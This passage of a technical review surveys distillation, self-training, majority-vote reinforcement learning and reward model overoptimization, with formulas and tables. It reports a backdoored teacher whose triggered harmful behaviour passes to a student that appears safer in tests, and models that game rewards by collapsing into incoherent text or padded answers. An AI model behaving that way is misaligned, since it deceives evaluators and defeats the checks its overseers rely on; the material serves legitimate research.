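Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, tested repetition directly. They used the name teacher hacking for a student that gets closer to its teacher while moving away from the truth. To measure this, they needed a known truth, so they let a third model, the oracle, define it:

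1. The oracle, a 3-billion-parameter model, wrote responses to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned both teacher and student on them.
2. The teacher supervised the student on a larger set of prompts, using soft targets.
3. On held-out prompts, the researchers measured the student's KL divergence from the teacher and from the oracle.

In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter teacher wrote one response to each of 200,000 summarization prompts, and a 250-million-parameter student trained on this fixed set for 50 epochs. The student's distance from the teacher kept falling, from about 13 to 9, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. The harm was small, since the distance from the oracle stayed roughly between 18.8 and 19.8. The same pattern appeared in translation and instruction following. Training for one to three epochs avoided the rise.

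Using fresh responses during training kept the student's distance from the oracle from rising. In one version, the teacher wrote a new response every time a prompt came up, so 50 epochs meant 10 million responses. In another, the student wrote the responses and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each token. In both, the student's distances from the teacher and the oracle fell throughout training. Replacing 10% of the fixed data with fresh responses from the student was enough to prevent the rise.

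Prompt variety mattered even when the number of responses stayed the same. Spreading 200,000 responses over half or a fifth of the prompts left the student further from the oracle, although its training loss and its distance from the teacher hardly changed. Using fewer prompts made almost no difference in translation, perhaps because those prompts were short sentences with little variety to begin with.

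The results with fresh responses cast doubt on the idea that teacher hacking is the copying of systematic errors. Fresh responses brought the student closer to the teacher than fixed ones did, so they should have made the student worse if closeness itself were harmful. More likely, the student learned the teacher's general behaviour, which helped, and also accidental details of the fixed responses, which eventually did more harm than good. Ordinary overfitting would usually increase the student's distance from the teacher on new prompts, but this happened only with the largest size gap, between the 800-million-parameter teacher and a 77-million-parameter student.

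Every student in the experiment was smaller than its teacher, and none had matched its teacher after 50 epochs, so the results don't show that fresh data always prevents copying. A larger student with enough fresh data could still return to its teacher's level, as in the experiments by Busbridge and colleagues.

### Students that fail to match their teachers

Several earlier experiments with image classifiers seem to contradict the idea that long training leads to copying. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found that students often can't match their teachers, even with the same architecture and thousands of epochs of training.

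Copying was nearly complete in the easiest task, recognizing handwritten digits. The teacher had trained on only 200 images and was about 85% accurate. Given enough images labelled by this teacher, a student with the same design agreed with it on more than 99% of test images, so it must have repeated more than 90% of the teacher's mistakes.

In a test on photographs of 100 kinds of object, a student with the same design as its teacher agreed with it on only 79% of the training images after 300 epochs and on 83% after 5,000. Longer training may not be the only cause of this small gain, because the longer runs were also done without weight decay.

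The student's initial parameters kept it from matching the teacher. The researchers began some runs from a mixture of the teacher's final parameters and random ones. When the teacher's share was 25% or less, the student settled on a different solution. At 37.5%, it reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher. Gradient descent can evidently get stuck far from the teacher's solution, even with more epochs of training.

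A student that fails to match its teacher can still share many of its errors. On test photographs, the students agreed with their teachers 77.2% of the time, while the teachers were right 70.5% of the time. Student and teacher must therefore have given the same wrong answer on at least 6.7% of the images. That is at least 23% of the teachers' errors, although the students would have made some of these errors without copying.

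Stanton and colleagues also show that the effect of matching a teacher more closely depends on the teacher's quality. In two experiments with the same kind of student, they added synthetic images to the training data. When the teacher was a single network of the same design as the student, the student trained without these images was more accurate than the teacher. Adding them raised the student's agreement with the teacher but lowered its accuracy toward the teacher's. When the teacher was an average of three such networks, which is more accurate than any one of them, adding images raised both agreement and accuracy.

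### Very long schedules that help

Beyer, Zhai and colleagues found in *Knowledge distillation* (2021) that students can keep improving far beyond the usual length of training. Their teacher was a large image classifier that needed about ten times as much computation as the student. For each image, both models received the same random crop, and the teacher computed new probabilities for it. In the most effective version, the researchers also blended pairs of images, which gave the student an almost endless supply of new inputs.

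On SUN397, a dataset of scene images, the student reached 68.3% accuracy after 100 epochs, 73.5% after 1,000 and 74.3% after 3,000, compared with 74.2% for the teacher. The same network trained from scratch on true labels reached 60.6%. The researchers extended training to up to a million epochs without overfitting.

However, when the teacher's probabilities for each image stayed fixed while the student saw varying crops, the student began to overfit after 600 epochs on ImageNet, a standard set of more than a million photographs. When the teacher and student saw the same crops, the student kept improving, and the longest run with blended images reached 82.3% accuracy, just below the teacher's 83.0%. As with Tiapkin and colleagues' fixed responses, long training was harmful only when the teacher's outputs weren't updated to match what the student saw.

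Beyer and colleagues were trying to compress the teacher, so reaching its accuracy was a success, though it would count as a failure in weak-to-strong generalization. The student was 82.3% accurate and the teacher 83.0%, so the student could have copied most of the teacher's mistakes, but the researchers didn't report how many it repeated.

The experiments differ mainly in whether approaching the teacher also means approaching the truth:

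| Experiment | Teacher | Effect of more training or data on true performance |
|---|---|---|
| Busbridge and colleagues | Smaller than the student | Improves, then falls back to the teacher's level |
| Stanton and colleagues | Same design as the student | Falls toward the teacher's level |
| Stanton and colleagues | Average of three networks | Improves slightly |
| Beyer and colleagues, matching crops | Much larger than the student | Improves until it is close to the teacher's |
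| Tiapkin and colleagues, fresh responses | Larger than the student | Improves throughout |

A developer compressing a strong teacher can train the student for a long time if the inputs stay varied. If the goal is for the student to outperform the teacher, the developer needs to limit how closely the student matches it.

### Self-distillation adds regularization

In self-distillation, a model teaches a new copy of itself. This can help even though the teacher has no information that the student lacks, partly because each round can filter the labels again.

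With a ridge penalty *λ*, a linear student learns a fraction *ψ*/(*ψ* + *λ*) of each component in its training labels. If a fresh student then trains on its outputs with the same penalty, it learns that fraction of what remains. After *k* rounds, the coefficient on component *i* is

$$w_i^{(k)} = \left(\frac{\psi_i}{\psi_i+\lambda}\right)^k s_i$$

where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the coefficient in the original labels. Slow components shrink much faster than fast ones. Take the earlier two-component example, in which the supervisor has the correct value of 1 on the fast component and an error of 0.3 on the slow one, and use a weak penalty of 0.01:

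| Rounds of training | Fast component (truth 1) | Slow component (truth 0) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.150 | 0.0226 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.075 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 0.961 | 0.019 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.0003 | 0.0090 |
| 50 | 0.608 | Almost 0 | 0.154 |

Four rounds of distillation give less than half the error of the best single penalty, 0.0048. Stopping one run at the best time would give a lower error than either. Beyond four rounds, further rounds add more error by removing parts of the truth than they eliminate by removing the supervisor's mistakes. By the 36th round the student is worse than the original supervisor, and eventually it predicts zero for everything.

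The number of rounds is therefore another duration to choose, but adding rounds has the opposite effect to adding steps. More steps within a round bring the student closer to its current teacher, including the teacher's errors, whereas more rounds move it further from the original labels, even where those labels were right. If every student fits its teacher perfectly, additional rounds have no effect. This may partly explain why EleutherAI's two rounds of relabelling brought no consistent gain, although the formula describes only linear students.

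### Weak teachers in pretraining

In work from 2026, developers combine a weak teacher with another source of information, which changes what the student learns in the long run. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) used real text as that source. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens, without repeating any, using a weighted mixture of the ordinary next-token loss on that text and the distillation loss.

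If the teacher's share of the loss is *α*, the best-fitting student gives each next token the probability

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{true}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{teacher}}$$

If the true probability is 0.9 and the teacher predicts 0.2, a student trained to convergence with *α* = 0.2 predicts 0.76. It copies a fifth of the teacher's error, and further training does not change that. With *α* = 1, which is pure distillation, it copies the whole error.

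Lu and Liu tested 24 teachers and six values of *α* from 0.2 to 1. Weak teachers worked best when *α* was low, and pure distillation was generally worse than a mixture. For example, a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, raised the student's average benchmark accuracy by 1.3% when *α* was 0.2, but the student's predictions of held-out text from its own training source got slightly worse.

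The benefit is also small, roughly half a percentage point, because the 1.3% is relative to a baseline accuracy of about 40%. The researchers chose the best of six values for each teacher and measure, which tends to exaggerate small gains.

The main experiments varied how long the teacher trained, but the student always trained on 50 billion tokens, so they don't show how long a weak teacher remains useful. With unlimited data, the true text alone would teach the student the right probabilities, and any weight on an imperfect teacher would make them less accurate. Busbridge and colleagues likewise concluded that distillation can't beat ordinary training when both have enough data and computation.

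### On-policy distillation from smaller teachers

In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own responses during training, and the teacher supplies next-token probabilities at each point. The student therefore trains on the kind of text it will produce in use, but the loss is still lowest when the student matches the teacher.

In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter student for 100 steps under a 4-billion-parameter teacher. The smaller teacher started out more accurate because it had already been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

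| | Average on four maths tests | Average on three coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 17.0% | 57.6% |
| Teacher | 48.8% | 61.5% |
| Student after ordinary on-policy distillation | 46.5% | 58.7% |
| Student after the new method | 51.8% | 60.9% |

The new method changes the student's target instead of limiting training. It compares the small model's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, then applies the same relative changes to the student's original probabilities. If reinforcement learning doubled the small model's probability for a token, the method doubles the student's original probability for it, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Weaknesses that the small model had both before and after reinforcement learning largely cancel out. A student that matches this target can therefore outperform the small model, though it did so only in maths.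 Yu and colleagues compared the methods after 100 steps each, so these results don't show the effect of longer training.

*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (Park, Bae and colleagues, 2026) tracks accuracy during training for a similar pair of models. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the student improved quickly and then levelled off. The paper's method trains the student with a verifier, a program that checks answers, and uses the teacher only to strengthen some of the resulting updates. With this method, the student reached the teacher's level in 33% to 67% fewer updates than with the verifier alone, and then surpassed the teacher.

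In this method, the teacher affects how fast the student learns, while the verifier determines what counts as success. Longer training therefore doesn't pull the student back to the teacher's level. But the verifier needs the ground truth to check answers, so the method can't help when only the teacher's outputs are available.

On-policy training can go wrong even with fresh responses. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) reports that students solving mathematics problems increasingly fell into loops as training continued, in one case repeating "I hope it is correct" 149 times. A teacher given such a loop also predicts more repetition, so the two models agree. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions made the KL divergence 63 times smaller. The training loss can therefore improve without any improvement in the student's reasoning. Tiapkin and colleagues saw no such problem with student-written responses,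 but their summaries were at most 128 tokens long, which left less room for loops.

Long training can also transfer errors that ordinary tests miss. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues with a teacher that had a backdoor, meaning that a particular trigger in the prompt caused harmful behaviour. Trained on prompts that sometimes contained the trigger, the student learned the harmful behaviour while becoming better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so it would have appeared to be getting safer in tests that left the trigger out. Limiting the influence of large differences between the student's and teacher's probabilities delayed the transfer in some settings, but didn't reliably prevent it as training continued.

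## Wrong labels, pseudolabels and repeated self-training

Before researchers trained strong models on weak models' labels, they studied ordinary training sets in which some labels were wrong. Most of these experiments used random errors, and early stopping works well at keeping a model from learning those. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to keep out, especially when a student labels its own data and then trains on its own mistakes.

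### Random wrong labels

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to every training image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network reached 100% accuracy on the training images but about 10% on new images, which is chance. A network that can do this can also memorize the wrong labels in a mostly correct training set, but it usually does so late in training. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, also from 2017, reported that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorize exceptions.

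Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) give figures for the cost of training too long in *DivideMix*. They replaced some of CIFAR-10's training labels with random ones and compared the best test accuracy during ordinary training with the average over the last ten epochs:

| Labels replaced at random | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86.8% | 82.7% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 57.9% |
| 80% | 62.9% | 26.1% |

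The best accuracy relies on oracle stopping. With half of the labels replaced, stopping there would have saved more than 21 percentage points.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2020) proved a version of this result for large neural networks in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*. They assume that the inputs form clusters and that most labels within a cluster are correct. The correct labels therefore push the parameters in a common direction, and the network fits them while its parameters are still close to their starting values. The parameters have to move much further to fit the wrong labels as well.

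Language models learn in the same order. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to find names in text after corrupting some of the labels. BERT learned the task quickly, then changed little for several epochs before it began to memorize the wrong labels. That plateau makes the exact stopping time less important.

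### Errors that follow a rule

A model's errors usually depend on the input, which can remove the plateau. When Burns and colleagues put all the errors on the longest questions, the students learned those errors much sooner than they learned a real supervisor's errors.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much the pattern of errors matters in reinforcement learning, in which a model samples several answers to each question and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The researchers computed the parameter update that correct rewards would produce on 636 mathematics problems. They then flipped some of the rewards, so that some right answers went unrewarded and some wrong ones were rewarded. They chose which rewards to flip either at random or by length, marking the longest right answers as wrong and the shortest wrong answers as right.

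They compared each update with the correct one using a cosine, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite:

| Rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

These are estimates for a very large batch of questions, and sampling error can push them slightly above 1. If a share *ε* of the rewards flips at random, the average update is 1 − 2*ε* times the correct one. With 20% flipped, 80% of the rewards push the right way and 20% push the opposite way, so the average update keeps the correct direction but is 60% as large. The length rule makes every error favour shorter answers, so the errors add up instead of cancelling. When 31% of the rewards are wrong under this rule, the update makes the model worse on average.

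Wilson and colleagues took these measurements at the start of training, so memorization can't explain the difference.

### How a student reinforces its own mistakes

Pseudolabeling was originally a way to make use of unlabelled data when true labels were scarce. The usual loop has five steps:

1. Train a model on a small set of examples with true labels.
2. Run it on unlabelled examples and treat its most likely answers as labels.
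3. Discard the pseudolabels about which the model is least confident.
4. Train on the remaining pseudolabels, usually together with the true labels.
5. Use the updated model to produce new pseudolabels, and repeat.

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.6. The pseudolabel treats this answer as certain, so training on it pushes the probability toward 1. When the model labels the example again, it may give the same wrong answer a probability of 0.9 without having seen any new evidence. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They reduced it by including a minimum number of truly labelled examples in every batch and training on blends of pairs of images.

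A confidence threshold excludes some mistakes before the model can reinforce them. *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020) uses a pseudolabel only when the model gives it a probability of at least 0.95. With 250 true labels, the method reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a low threshold reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. But a threshold can't exclude mistakes the model makes confidently. Longer training tends to raise confidence in wrong answers, so more of them can pass the same threshold.

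Another precaution is to train each new student from fresh weights, so that it doesn't start with the wrong labels its predecessor memorized. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2020) found in *Self-Training with Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification* that this was sometimes better than continuing from the old weights. However, the new student can still learn the same mistakes from the pseudolabels.

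Early-learning regularization tries to preserve what the student learned before it began to memorize. Liu, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, using the loss

$$L = \text{CE}(p, y) + \lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_j p_j t_j\Big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy between the student's probabilities *p* and the given label *y*, and *t<sub>j</sub>* is a running average of the probabilities the student has given to answer *j* on this example. The last term falls when the student's current answer agrees with its earlier ones. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" but the student has been answering "dog", this term counteracts the effect of the wrong label. With 40% random errors in CIFAR-10's labels, the method raised accuracy from about 82% to 89%.

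Like the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, this also protects any systematic error that the student picked up early.

### The number of rounds

Xie and colleagues ran three rounds of self-training with their largest network, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 87.6% to 88.1% and then 88.4%. Every round included the true labels for ImageNet's training images, which limited how far the students could drift from the correct labels.

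Wu, Yang and Sun (2026), in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, studied repeated self-training in linear models. The first model learns from labels with random noise. In each later round, a new student gets fresh inputs and learns only from the previous model's predictions. There are always more features than examples, and each student uses the smallest-norm weights that fit its labels exactly.

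Suppose the correct answers depend on one direction in the inputs with variance *ψ*, and every other direction has variance 1. Let *A* be the average square of the correct answers, *σ*² the variance of the noise in the first labels, and *τ* the number of features divided by the number of examples, minus 1. After *t* rounds, the average squared error on new inputs is

$$A\left(1 - \left(\frac{\psi}{\psi+\tau}\right)^{t+1}\right)^2 + V_t$$

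The first part is the truth that the students have forgotten, which grows with every round. The second part, *V<sub>t</sub>*, is random error. It starts at slightly more than *σ*²/*τ* and then follows

$$V_t = \frac{V_{t-1}}{1+\tau} + \frac{A\tau}{\psi^2}\left(\frac{\psi}{\psi+\tau}\right)^{2t+2}$$

so each round shrinks the old random error and adds a little more, because the student happens to see some inputs and not others.

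With twice as many features as examples, a variance of 100 in the important direction, *A* = 1 and *σ*² = 0.25, the formulas give:

| Round | Forgotten truth | Random error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (first model) | 0.0001 | 0.2501 | 0.2502 |
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.1251 | 0.1255 |
| 2 | 0.0009 | 0.0627 | 0.0635 |
| 7 | 0.0059 | 0.0021 | 0.0080 |
| 20 | 0.0356 | 0.0001 | 0.0357 |
| 70 | 0.2567 | Almost 0 | 0.2567 |

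Seven rounds are best here, with an error about 31 times smaller than the first model's. From round 69 on, the student is worse than the first model. Each student has half as many examples as features, so its examples leave half of the directions undetermined, and it sets its weights there to zero. The random error is spread evenly over all directions, so about half of it disappears each round. But the inputs vary so much in the important direction that almost any sample determines it, so the student's weight there shrinks by only 1% per round.

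The best number of rounds depends on the difference between how fast the truth and the noise shrink. If all directions have the same variance, the two shrink together, and further rounds either always help or always hurt. When the truth has several parts, the students lose the parts in low-variance directions first.

The theory assumes that the errors in the first labels are random. Repeated self-training would not remove a systematic error in a high-variance direction, because it would preserve that error as well as it preserves the true signal.

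Wu and colleagues also tried this with image classifiers. They trained a network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with 40% of the labels corrupted at random, then trained each of four successors from scratch on fresh images labelled by the one before. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. With 80% of the labels corrupted, test error was still falling after four rounds. The rise is small, but both results fit the theory, in which noisier labels justify more rounds.

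### Learning from majority answers

Reinforcement learning can shorten a round of self-training to a single step. In test-time reinforcement learning (*TTRL*), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each question 64 times and used the most common answer as the pseudolabel. Answers that matched it earned a reward of 1 and the others earned 0. They took a new vote after each update, so the pseudolabels changed as the model learned.

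The researchers trained the model on the test questions themselves, but without the correct answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, average accuracy changed as follows:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

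After training, the model's average single answer was more accurate than the original model's majority vote on every test that Zuo and colleagues compared, even though the first pseudolabels were no more accurate than that vote. On MATH-500, the model's accuracy during training stayed close to that of the same model trained with the correct answers.

A wrong pseudolabel can still produce mostly correct rewards. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a question, and the most common answer becomes the pseudolabel. Three answers are wrong in the same way, one is right, and the other six are wrong and all different. The three matching answers earn a reward they shouldn't, and the right answer earns nothing. The other six correctly earn nothing, so six of the ten rewards are correct. Early in training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudolabels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

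This protection weakens as the model becomes more consistent. If eight of the ten answers were the same wrong one, with one right answer and one other wrong answer, only one of the ten rewards would be correct.

The other reason is that the model can correct its answer to one question by training on others. Wilson and colleagues found that a question's own rewards accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, because every update combines so many questions. They looked at 76 questions on which the majority answer was wrong in the first batch. For 82% of them, an update based on majority votes still made correct answers more likely.

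He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, removed this help by training on one problem at a time. They rewarded the model for confident answers instead of majority answers, which has a similar effect. In 22 of 25 cases, training only made the model more confident in the answer it was already most likely to give, right or wrong. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. Yet when they trained on each of six problems where training mostly reinforced wrong answers, the model learned to solve two other problems it had previously got wrong.

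### The collapse

Continued training on majority answers can undo these gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on majority answers to DAPO, a set of 17,398 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. Its accuracy peaked at about twice the original level after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving.

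By step 1,200, the model answered every question with a string of incoherent text followed by a final answer of 1. This maximizes the reward, which depends only on whether each answer matches the majority answer to the same question. The reward and the KL divergence from the original model both rose suddenly at the time of the collapse.

Repeated questions can't explain the decline, because accuracy peaked roughly halfway through the first epoch or earlier. At 16 problems per step, one epoch of DAPO takes about 1,087 steps.

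Theory explains why the model becomes more certain of its majority answers. Suppose the most common answer to a question has probability *p*, and each update has a penalty of strength *β* for moving away from the current model. He and colleagues show that an update carried to its optimum would change this probability to *p*′, where

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\, \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *β* = 1, three such updates would raise an answer's probability from 40% to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real updates are smaller but go in the same direction. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that training on majority votes drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, even when that answer is wrong.

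The formula treats each question separately, so it doesn't explain why a model would give the same answer to all of them. Wilson and colleagues' measurements suggest how this could happen. Wrong majority answers do little harm while they push the model in unrelated directions, because the errors mostly cancel. Once the model starts to favour one answer across many questions, the errors push it in the same direction and would no longer cancel. Wilson and colleagues didn't test this, because they analyzed only the first 20 steps, when the errors still mostly cancelled.

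Collapse has occurred with several models and rewards. He et al. compared five rewards based on a model's own answers or confidence, and all of them improved accuracy and then reduced it. Some led to very short answers and others to repetitive text. Tuning the settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable run failed after about 1,000 steps, or four epochs. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports failures under prolonged training for every model it tested except Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That model stayed stable on mathematics with majority voting, but collapsed after about 200 steps when the reward was its own confidence.

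Models collapse at such different times that no fixed number of steps is a safe limit. In He and colleagues' experiments with majority voting, almost all of Llama-3.1-8B's rewards were wrong by step 40, and almost all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's were wrong by step 200. For a related Qwen model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, more than 80% of the rewards were correct throughout.

A collapsed model can still look normal in other ways. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that models trained on majority votes kept writing largely structured reasoning after the collapse but ended it with a wrong but consistent answer. Their scores on coding and general-knowledge tests hardly changed. Shafayat and colleagues instead saw incoherent text, so the appearance of the reasoning doesn't reliably show whether a model has collapsed.

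### Keeping the gains

Early stopping preserved most of the gains in Shafayat and colleagues' experiment. They set aside 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, with correct answers. Accuracy on these problems peaked at nearly the same step as on the other test sets, so stopping there gave close to the best result on all of them. The method still requires a few true labels. At its peak, the model had only about 75% of the accuracy that training on correct answers eventually reached, and early stopping can't close that gap.

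Training on fewer problems can prevent the collapse. In experiments by He and colleagues, the same model trained for 600 steps stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. Once a model settles on one answer to each question in a small set, all its answers to a question earn the same reward and it has nothing left to learn. A large set keeps supplying questions on which its answers disagree, and the model can easily make them agree by always giving the same answer. This would explain why Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small test sets, could run up to 80 passes without such a collapse.

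Training on a small set of problems can help even when its pseudolabels are wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which almost all the original majority answers were incorrect. The model became more consistent on these problems without learning to solve them, but its accuracy on two other tests improved.

Shafayat and colleagues also prevented the collapse by choosing easier problems. They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model's answers agreed most, which requires no true labels. Accuracy held up over three epochs and came close to that of a model trained on the full set with correct answers. They also tried the third that the original model most often got right, which does require correct answers. In that run the reward quickly levelled off at around 0.9, leaving little more to gain from consistency. They warn that the model might still collapse with more training.

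Another option is to collect the majority answers once, from the original model, and never update them. The student can then no longer earn a higher reward just by making its answers agree with each other. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this made training much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with updated labels. But a student that perfectly fits fixed labels reproduces every wrong majority answer. The student may also learn less from fixed labels. Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh votes but provided far less of the correct update once training was under way.

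Newer methods filter the votes by confidence or count them differently. According to *MS-TTRL* (2026), most still depend on how often the model gives each answer. Like a confidence threshold, they therefore have difficulty with a wrong answer that the model gives consistently.

Training on majority votes can also raise accuracy less than training on correct labels well before any collapse. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, 20 steps of training on majority votes raised the accuracy of the model's majority answers on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while 20 steps of training on correct answers raised it to 84.5%. The errors in successive updates were nearly unrelated, but over the nine steps measured, they built up slightly faster than they would have by chance.

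## Optimizing against a reward model for too long

The models that collapsed on majority answers earned the reward without solving the problems. Something similar can happen when the reward comes from a separate reward model. Developers usually train this model on pairs of responses that people have compared, then use it to score new responses because this is cheaper than paying people to do it. Its score is the proxy reward. The gold reward is a more trusted score that researchers use to judge the result, such as ratings from people or from a much larger model. If training goes on for too long, the proxy reward can keep rising while the gold reward falls, which researchers call overoptimization or reward hacking.

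### Exploiting errors instead of copying them

Training on labels moves a student toward the supervisor's answer to each question, right or wrong. With a reward model, the student writes its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the student never has to reproduce the reward model's judgements. This training is in effect a search for high scores, and some of the highest scores go to responses that the reward model overrates.

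Most methods also penalize the student for moving away from its starting point. The usual measure of this movement is the KL divergence between the student's current distribution of responses and its original one. If the penalty has strength *λ*, the student with the best balance of reward and penalty gives response *y* the probability

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

where *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*) is the original probability, *r*(*y*) is the proxy reward and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

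Suppose a student starts out giving a good answer 30% of the time, a poor one 69.9% of the time and a long, padded one 0.1% of the time. Their true values are 1, 0 and −1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the padded answer a 2, so it is right about 99.9% of what the student writes before training. Weakening the penalty has this effect:

| Penalty *λ* | Good answers | Padded answers | Proxy reward | True value |
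|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 30% | 0.1% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 75% | 2% | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| 1/3 | 85% | 6% | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 1/4 | 82% | 15% | 1.11 | 0.67 |
| 1/6 | 43% | 57% | 1.57 | −0.15 |
| 1/8 | 9% | 91% | 1.91 | −0.82 |

At first the student improves mostly by replacing poor answers with good ones. But the formula multiplies the weight of good answers by e<sup>1/*λ*</sup> and that of padded answers by e<sup>2/*λ*</sup>, so padded answers eventually make up most of its output. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that the gap between training on the gold reward and training on the proxy grows exponentially with the size of the reward model's error and with 1/*λ*.

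This rise and fall resembles the one in students trained on weak labels, but the damage can be greater. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly is as accurate as the supervisor, whereas one that exploits a reward model can end up far worse than it was before training. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is also a poor guide to the damage, because training changes which responses it has to score. An error on one response in a thousand can ruin the student if training makes that kind of response common.

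### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of people. It compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of the comparisons to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a student against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. Most students had 1.2 billion parameters.

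They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the student writes *n* responses and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. This doesn't change the student's parameters, but *n* plays the same role as training length. If ties are negligible, the KL divergence between the chosen responses and ordinary ones is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

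The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The derivation starts by ranking all possible responses by score, with ranks running from 0 to 1. The best of *n* responses falls at rank *u* with density *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives the formula.

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the gold reward if *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and the student's initial gold reward is 0:

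$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients *α* and *β* depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, *α* describes how much the student gains at first, and *β* describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain.

For best-of-*n*, the slope of the gold reward is *α* − 2*βd*. It reaches zero at *d* = *α*/2*β*, where the gold reward peaks at *α*²/4*β*. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples:

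| Samples (*n*) | KL divergence | *d* | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, ten samples give most of the benefit, and the gold reward would return to its starting level at about 24 million samples. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000.

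For reinforcement learning, the slope is *α* − *β* log *d* − *β*. The peak is therefore at

$$d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

and the gold reward there is *β* times this distance. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.4, for instance, the gold reward peaks at about 1.8 when the KL divergence is 20 nats. It returns to zero at *d* = e<sup>*α*/*β*</sup>, which is always e (about 2.7) times as far out as the peak.

In runs without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the steps. By this formula, a student that peaks after 1,000 steps would lose all its gains by about step 2,700. This is only a rough guide, and the formula doesn't hold near the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

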